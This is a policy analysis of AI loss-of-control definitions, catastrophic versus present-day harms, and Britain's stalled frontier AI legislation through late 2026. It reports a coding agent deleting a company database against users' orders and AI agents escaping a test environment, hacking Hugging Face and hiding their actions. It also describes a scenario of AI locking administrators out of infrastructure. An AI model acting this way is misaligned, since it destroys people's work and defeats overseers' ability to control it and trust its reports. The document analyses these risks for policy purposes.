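One way to reduce the dilemma is to agree now on an action and on the evidence that would trigger it. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions such "if-then" commitments in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and participants in Ottawa suggested measurable triggers for a government response. A developer might promise, for example, to stop releasing a model's parameters if tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. People who expect this capability in 2027 could support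 the same promise as people who expect it in 2040. But the trigger must leave enough time to respond, and the test must work even if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### When has control been lost?

Some disagreements about when loss of control could happen come from disagreement over whether it must be hard to reverse. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues count it as loss of control only if there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two definitions using a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's database after users had told it to change nothing. Loss of control has already happened if the European definition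 is read literally, but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people easily regained control of the agent.

Stix and colleagues tried to replace this single term with three degrees. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as with the deleted database. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports run very slowly until people take the systems offline. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

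Stix and colleagues read 130 works to see which of these kinds of loss of control people usually have in mind, and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost. Eight of those were bounded, including engineered pandemics, a major war and failures of national infrastructure, and the other four ended in human extinction. None was a deviation. The researchers infer that experts reserve the term "loss of control" for events much worse than today's accidents. That is plausible, but they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which would probably include few minor accidents.

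They scored each of the 12 from 0 to 100 on severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. They used the estimated economic loss for both:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so a tenfold increase in the loss adds only about seven points. A disaster that costs $55 trillion, a tenth of the maximum, scores 93. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues took that line from a US government threshold for national emergencies and adjusted it for inflation.

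The larger problem is that each scenario gets the same score for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues explain that the literature had too little information about duration for a separate estimate, and that longer disasters usually cost more. But an earthquake that does $500 billion of damage in a minute and a fraud that costs $500 billion over twenty years would both score 79 for persistence. The chart therefore can't show a severe harm that ends quickly or a moderate one that nobody can stop, the cases where a separate measure of recoverability would be most useful.

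Stix and colleagues' definition of persistence also leaves out repair. They compare stopping a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again. In the database incident, the users could easily stop the agent, but stopping it would not bring back the data unless somebody had kept a copy. Stix and colleagues also excluded the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome was too uncertain. That loss may be one of the hardest changes to reverse, since there might be no single moment when people noticed it and decided to stop it.

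### Which harms can be undone?

If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal £2,000 and the bank refunds the money, the victim has largely recovered. Other harms last for years, even if the person eventually recovers. Bengio and colleagues report signs of falling demand for young workers in some jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. A graduate who can't get a first job may later find another career, but will have lost several years of pay and experience. If a patient dies because a medical algorithm missed a disease, compensating the family doesn't undo the harm.

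Ongoing harms cannot always be undone. The person shown in a fake sexual image may persuade a website to delete it but can't know who has saved a copy. Similarly, a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Skills can disappear too. A participant in Ottawa worried that after "deep automatization" nobody would know how to do certain work by hand, and by then the people who could have taught it might have retired.

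A country can often recover from a catastrophe, though each death in it is irreversible. Whether a harm is recoverable therefore depends partly on whether the question is about a person or a society, although extinction is irreversible for both. If a consultation paper asks only whether harms are "reversible", someone thinking about a victim's life will answer differently from someone thinking about national income.

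### Paying to keep a choice open

Economists have argued for extra caution when damage is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made a similar one the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a government could build on a stretch of wild land. It can't restore the land after building, but it can still build later if it waits. When the government expects to learn more about the land's value, waiting has value because it leaves the government free to use what it learns. This holds even if the government is not especially afraid of risk.

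The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. To use invented figures, suppose that publishing a model's parameters would bring £100 million of benefits in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case copies in circulation would cause £800 million of damage in the second year. Researchers will find out at the end of the first year whether it is dangerous.

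| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | £200 million | –£600 million | £40 million |
| Never publish | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Wait a year, publish only if safe | £100 million | £0 | £80 million |

If the only choices were to publish now or never, the government should allow publication, because publishing now is worth £40 million and never publishing is worth nothing. Waiting is worth £80 million, although it gives up a year of benefits.

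Waiting is the best choice in this example only because publication is irreversible and the researchers learn something during the year. If the developer could recall every copy after a year, publishing at once would be best, even though the model might be dangerous. It would bring £200 million if the model was safe and £100 million if it was dangerous, an expected £180 million. If the researchers learned nothing during the year, waiting would have no value. The government would still refuse publication in the second year because the expected damage of £160 million would exceed the £100 million benefit.

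This second condition is harder to meet with AI than with wild land. We learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from a year without one, so a delay has to be used for tests and research, which somebody must pay for. The argument still gives a reason to treat irreversible releases differently from other products. A House of Commons committee did so when it called for safeguards on them, and the EU's code does so when it considers whether a harm would be hard to reverse.

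The main objection is that delay can also do irreversible harm. If the model would help doctors find a treatment, some patients will die during the year of waiting, and the government can't compensate them later. In the example, waiting stops being the better choice if the first year's benefits exceed £140 million. A respondent who expects AI to cure diseases soon might estimate benefits far above that, while one who expects a slightly better office assistant would not. People who accept Arrow and Fisher's reasoning and agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about delay, because they expect different benefits.

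A delay may also fail to keep the choice open. If one country holds back a model and a company elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous one, the first country gives up the benefits and still suffers the damage. Christiano argues for fixing security before going further partly to avoid this problem. Developers would lose perhaps six to 12 months now so that a later pause could work. Pausing too soon is also politically risky. If a government stops development when "people still won't understand what's at stake" (Patel's subtitle for the debate with Erdil), voters may see only the lost benefits, and ministers may find it harder to pause again when the danger is closer.

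## Do catastrophic and present-day harms compete for attention?

Preparing for a disaster years away takes staff, money and parliamentary time that a government could use to help people AI is already harming. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who agrees that people should worry about an apocalypse. But Mollick has many other worries, including AI's effects on jobs and schools, and fears that nobody will discuss them if the whole debate is about whether AI will kill everyone.

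### The distraction argument

Some critics add that the distraction benefits the companies. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development because the technology might threaten humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. Lennard found the timing suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But this opposition to present-day harms also counts against the argument, since it was growing even as executives talked about extinction.

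Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, is more concerned with power. After Britain's 2023 summit, he wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that whoever gets attention also gets influence. Welfare claimants wrongly turned down by an algorithm have little of either, and so do the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT for $2 an hour or less. Marsh accepted that governments should consider speculative security risks, but he wanted British ministers, who had made frontier risks the summit's subject, to counterbalance wealthy companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also warned against distraction and called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

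*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

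Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that it also led to the worry about extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. More attention to one risk need not mean less for another, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. Distraction may still occur, but these arguments show that the critics have not proved it. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

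### The case for planning for the worst

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. In response, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Price gives the example, among others, of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers warned that its seals might fail in cold weather, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. By that standard, someone raising the risk only has to show that it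 might not be extremely small, while a critic who wants to set it aside has to show that it is.

A harsher version of this complaint is that working only on biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports this as a common worry among people who fear uncontrollable AI.

The obvious objection is that anyone could demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster. Joelle Pineau, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, said that "when you put an infinite cost, you can't have any rational discussion" about other outcomes, according to Read's *Annex A* to a Westminster Foundation for Democracy policy brief. Price accepts that this is a problem when probabilities are minuscule, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from minuscule.

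Price's rule also doesn't cover how to divide a budget. A risk can deserve serious attention and still need only a small team, if nobody knows how to spend more money on it usefully. To divide the money, a government has to compare what an extra million pounds would achieve against each harm.

### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues argue that the quarrel rests on a caricature of two camps, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment". In this caricature, Ethics cares about bias, inequality and exploited workers and sees the causes as social, while Alignment cares about extinction and sees a technical problem. Bristow and colleagues think there are real differences behind the caricature. People closer to Alignment think it much more likely that AI agents will escape human control, and they tend to give weight to the greatest number of people, including future generations. People closer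 to Ethics tend to put those who already carry the heaviest burdens first.

But people also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether open models will be dangerous. These disagreements do not divide them into two consistent groups. A trade unionist, for example, might think superintelligence is a fantasy, fear the power of AI companies and want strict tests before any model is released.

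### Does fear of extinction reduce other fears?

Discussion of catastrophic harms could reduce public concern about present-day harms, the space they get in official papers, or the funding and legislation devoted to them. Evidence for one of these effects is only weak evidence for the others, because people can worry about both extinction and fraud, but a minister with a fixed budget who spends more on one has less for the other.

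The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

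They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how great its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with people who read nothing.

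| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
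| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The p-values here are adjusted because testing many hypotheses produces some false alarms.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from present-day harms is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third study, where the figures imply a 95% range for the change of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. A large drop therefore looks unlikely among Americans, though half the participants in the second study were British.

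In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. But they rated the two about equally on impact, even though extinction would be worse than a biased hiring decision. This suggests that survey ratings of "impact" are a poor measure of severity.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Longer exposure can change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The audience had chosen to attend. The reported changes all concern existential risk, so they do not show whether the audience became less worried about anything else. The experiments also do not test Marsh's complaint, which is about governments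 and the people who influence them.

### Which warnings move people to act?

Some campaigners who fear catastrophe have concluded that they should talk about other harms instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend mobilising the public around jobs, children, relationships and mental health. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations involved in campaigning or policy, and they want public pressure on these issues to lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

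An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas someone rating them one by one can give them all high marks.

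Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. But weapons of mass destruction scored better than inequality or mental health, so messages about present-day harms did not always do better than those about catastrophes. Wording also mattered, as one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth rather than last.

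The test measured which messages people said would move them, not whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for extinction to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

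They also argue, but do not test, that anger about everyday harms will lead to protection against catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They admit that a campaign about chatbots and children could instead end with an age limit, which would do nothing to prevent engineered pandemics.

### Space in official papers

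If catastrophic harms had crowded present-day harms out of official documents, they should take up a lot of space there. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and executive orders, by the risks they covered. A document could count under several risks.

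| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

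Privacy and fraud appear more often than any of the catastrophic risks in the table. Jobs get little space, which lends some support to Mollick's complaint that governments neglect them, but AI that pursues its own goals, the usual threat in extinction scenarios, gets almost as little.

These counts need some caution. The appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of weapons under each other's headings, so those two rows may be swapped. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same classifications, warns that the model tends to find coverage that is not there. The set of documents excludes most general laws, so an ordinary ban on hiring discrimination does not count even if it applies to an employer's AI. A six-year total also cannot show displacement; researchers would have to check whether mentions of discrimination fell as mentions of dangerous capabilities rose.

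### Money and law

Marsh's main evidence about money is that technology companies spent €113 million lobbying the EU in 2022, while a leading fund for civil-society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year. This shows how much richer the industry is than its critics, but not that money moved from present-day harms to catastrophic ones, because companies also lobby on many other issues.

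Spending by charitable foundations is a closer comparison. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety research, has given roughly $336 million since 2017, according to Granted AI, a commercial site about grants. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* describes a newer $500 million fund for public-interest work on AI, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists projects on education, journalism and the economic effects of AI. The two large sums are not equivalent, since the first was given over several years and most of the second has yet to be spent. Both sums make it hard to argue that foundations have abandoned present-day problems, but nobody has shown what foundations would have funded had there been less talk of extinction.

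A recent change in European law looks more like displacement. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the rules for many "high-risk" uses will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include screening CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), so people treated unfairly by such systems will wait longer for protection. However, the law firm Cooley attributes the delay to the fact that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The reform also added new prohibitions.

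Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

### Shared remedies and separate ones

Catastrophic and present-day harms often have the same causes. A company racing a rival may cut short its tests for both bias and help with biological weapons, and if nobody can hold it to account, it has little reason to test for either properly. Bristow and colleagues find that people on both supposed sides recognise these pressures and support many of the same policies.

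After several suicides linked to chatbots, a government might require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues note that all of these measures could later help with catastrophic risks. Incident reports could also serve both purposes, because a regulator that learns about small failures may spot a pattern before a large one occurs. Marsh thought that government testing of frontier models could support checks on AI used in welfare or transport, provided that testers did not look only for exotic dangers.

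A shared regulator would still have to divide its staff. Testing a loan system for discrimination requires data about applicants, while testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and tight security. As another example of a trade-off, Swoboda and colleagues write that removing biased and toxic material from training data may do nothing to stop a future system from pursuing its own goals.

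The biggest difference between present-day and catastrophic harms is whether redress is possible afterwards. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm needs an explanation, an appeal and perhaps compensation, which the law can provide because the applicant and the lender are both still there. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no court to order compensation, so the law could help only by preventing it.

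Liability can fail even in a catastrophe that most people survive. Suppose a company with £20 billion of assets causes £100 billion of damage. It can pay at most a fifth of the bill. A £20 billion disaster would already bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. A government could require insurance, but insurers may refuse to cover losses on that scale. For these harms, the government needs rules that apply before release, such as compulsory tests, security against theft and the power to block a launch.

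Rules for the two kinds of harm may also need to cover different systems. A law that applies only to the largest models will miss a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly. Newsom gave a similar reason for the veto, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Limiting a law to listed uses, such as hiring and lending, would cover that program but might leave out a dangerous model stolen before anyone has used it.

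## What did Britain ask, and why has no frontier AI law followed?

Britain has not passed a law for the largest AI models or for listed uses of AI. Conservative ministers wrote in February 2024 that every country would eventually need binding rules, and a few months later Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced or consulted on a frontier AI bill.

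### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out proposals for regulating AI in a white paper, a government policy document that usually comes before any legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. A new central team would keep the regulators consistent and look for gaps between them.

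This design suits harms that fall within one regulator's field. For example, the financial regulator already supervises a bank whose algorithm turns down borrowers unfairly. The design suits frontier AI less well, because the same model may draft legal letters, sort hospital records and find flaws in software, and no single regulator is responsible for the company that trained it.

The government response, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), came 11 months later. Officials summarised the evidence under ten headings: the principles, a legal duty on regulators to consider them, the central team, monitoring, regulators' skills, tools for trustworthy AI, legal responsibility, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), testbeds and "final thoughts". Most of these headings are about how regulation should work, and none mentions a harm. Someone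 who thought loss of control was unlikely but would be permanent could have said so under foundation models or "final thoughts".

Officials reported "strong support from stakeholders across society". Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed the approach. Their support is weak evidence that the approach would prevent serious harm, since it relied on voluntary measures by developers like them. Donelan also wrote that the government had built on feedback in setting up the central team. But ministers had already proposed the team in the white paper, so respondents seem to have confirmed that decision rather than prompted it.

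### How officials described the risks

Donelan divided the dangers into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. A biased hiring tool would be a societal harm, a criminal's use of AI would be a misuse risk, and a system that acts without human direction would be an autonomy risk. The categories are based on how a harm arises, so each can include both minor and catastrophic harms. Misuse, for example, includes using AI to fake an invoice or to engineer a pathogen.

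In the executive summary, officials also sorted risks by timing, listing electoral interference, discrimination and intellectual property among the "key issues of today" and biosecurity and AI alignment among "the most pressing risks of tomorrow". The summary gives no probability for any of these risks and does not separate repairable from irreparable damage. Officials had discussed the likelihood of an existential threat in the October 2023 papers, but without giving a figure.

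The glossary defines artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. According to it, some companies thought they might build such AI within twenty years, while other experts expected it to take many decades, if it ever happened. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, falls within the companies' twenty years.

DSIT used this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Officials accepted that every country would eventually need some compulsory measures, and set out a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. But they argued that rules made before the risks were properly understood would deprive the country of benefits and make it slower to adapt. The government said it would "legislate when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", wording that doesn't specify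 what evidence would be enough.

### A promise without a bill

Parliamentary committees gave ministers conflicting advice. In August 2023, the Commons technology committee asked for a "tightly focused" AI law in November's King's Speech, which lists the bills a government plans for the next session. The committee warned that the coming election would otherwise delay any such law until the end of 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. In early 2024, the Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated wanted more attention to near-term dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation, IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reported.

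The voluntary approach was already showing weaknesses. Leading developers had agreed at the 2023 summit to share their most powerful models with governments for testing, and Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test them. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by the following spring, MPs had found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

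Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that year's King's Speech contained a similar commitment. No bill followed, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. MPs had warned that delay could mean waiting until the end of 2025, but not even a draft bill had appeared by then. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by October 2026.

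### The AI Growth Lab

The government did seek views on a different proposal, a "sandbox", or supervised trial, in which firms could sell AI products that existing rules hinder. The call for evidence, DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026. Under the proposal, ministers would suspend or change particular rules for a limited time, watch the results, and make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less than a full act.

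One example was radiology. British law requires a registered health professional to take responsibility for each medical X-ray or CT scan, so an AI system can flag a possible tumour but cannot legally report on the scan by itself. In a Growth Lab pilot, a hospital might let the system write the report by itself under supervision. Other examples were delivery robots on pavements and environmental assessments for planning applications.

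Officials asked which rules should be "red lines" that no pilot could change, and suggested consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. This gave people worried about present-day harms specific rules to defend. But the proposal aimed to remove obstacles for companies that use AI, so it offered much less to people who wanted new duties for companies that build frontier models.

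The Lab does account for recoverability. Pilots would be temporary, officials could stop one at any time, and customers would keep their usual rights to redress. But stopping a pilot would not help a patient whose cancer the system had already missed, so the value of this power depends on how quickly supervisors notice mistakes.

DSIT cited an earlier call for evidence, in which 60% of responding businesses saw regulation as a barrier to adopting AI, as evidence that rules hold companies back. Businesses chose whether to respond, so the figure does not show what most British businesses think. The government has since broken up DSIT, a change that peers questioned in July 2026, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

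### New pressure in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

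Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, sought a law for quite different reasons. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee described sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. It found the existing law "patchy and confused", and objected that large developers could pass liability to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. It wanted a new oversight body and regulation of the whole supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

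The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so Labour ministers were defending much the same arrangement that Conservative ministers had proposed in 2023.

### Guardrails for growth

Meanwhile, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was investigating frontier AI. On 13 October, it questioned three panels in one afternoon. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. The last panel consisted of the head of the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

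Members had prepared more pointed questions than the government had asked in either exercise. These included whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deception, unauthorised copying and signs that human control was failing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). Members also chose the witnesses, so the evidence is no more representative than the replies to an open consultation, but the companies did have to face their critics' claims in public.

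The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) five weeks later. The committee noted that the head of MI5 had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. It also wanted Britain to use AI widely. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to yearly output, but argued that this depends on public trust, which recent incidents had damaged.

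They identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The table adds a consequence of each gap and the disagreement to which it matters most.

| Gap | What could happen as a result | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Officials measure a risk but cannot say whether it is too high | Severity and probability |
| No legal power to access models | A company refuses a test | Probability |
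| No independent check of safety claims | The public has only the company's word | Probability |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use before release | Harm begins inside the company | Timing |
| No proof of safety required before release | A company launches first and investigates later | Probability |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Other companies repeat a mistake | Probability |
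| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A dangerous system stays on sale | Recoverability |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Copies of a dangerous model spread for good | Recoverability |
| Weak liability and redress | Victims bear the cost | Recoverability |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Warnings arrive late or never | Timing |

The first gap makes several of the others harder to fill. Suppose the AI Security Institute estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) that a company's model would help someone kill thousands of people within a year. That is 100 times the chance at which a risk generally enters the government's internal security assessment, but officials use that threshold to decide what to plan for, not what to forbid. Two officials could accept the institute's estimate and still disagree about whether the company should release the model.

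The institute is not a regulator, so in practice the company decides whether to go ahead with the release, even if there is agreement that it should not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments differ.

British law would have limited reach over irreversible model releases, because Parliament could stop a British developer from publishing a dangerous model but not a foreign one. Most of the leading open and closed models come from American and Chinese firms. Members were particularly concerned about the growing number of Chinese open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control.

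Partly for such reasons, members thought no single measure would be enough and proposed five that would work together: specific rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. Digital rights could help someone an algorithm has treated unfairly, while the convention might apply to a dangerous model abroad. The report therefore covers ongoing as well as catastrophic harms, but it leaves the government to explain how the laws would fit together.

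Alongside the report, the committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Because the call came from a committee of MPs, the answers will inform recommendations to ministers, who can reject them.

### The minister's case against a bill

On 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at Labour's party conference, the minister claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made developing a frontier language model there illegal. Narayan therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as reported in *UK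 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on its own material or material it has licensed. One that uses other people's work without permission risks being sued but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright can make training in Britain expensive, but a company with enough money could pay for the licences.

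A developer can also train its model elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened there. British customers can still use a model trained in California, and criminals anywhere can use one to attack a British hospital. Even a real ban on building superintelligence in Britain would do little to stop either.

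The argument about infrastructure is about a shortage that could end. The previous government committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023, and ministers still want more computing power in Britain. If the supposed ban rests only on a lack of data centres, each new one weakens it.

A better argument for caution is that Parliament changes laws slowly while the technology changes fast. A government witness told a UK Parliament committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming, and gave the AI Growth Lab as an example of a more flexible approach. A threshold for computing power, for instance, could soon be out of date. But this is mainly an objection to writing technical details into an act. Parliament could set the duties and let a regulator update the tests, and the business committee asked for regulation flexible enough to keep up.

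### The measures of 12 October

On 12 October, the day before the companies gave evidence, Narayan took a firmer line. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the minister said, and told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the accompanying measures.

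The government would make more use of frontier AI to defend its own systems. Two pilots had already helped find and fix over 1,000 possible vulnerabilities. Officials would study how organisations could report near misses and how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control.

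These measures overlap with the gap in incident reporting that the committee identified, but most were reviews or plans. The bill also applies mainly to organisations that might be attacked. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Better defences make a hospital safer from every attacker, whichever model they use, but these duties would not oblige developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, later acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

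### The institute's letter

On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They remained "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026).

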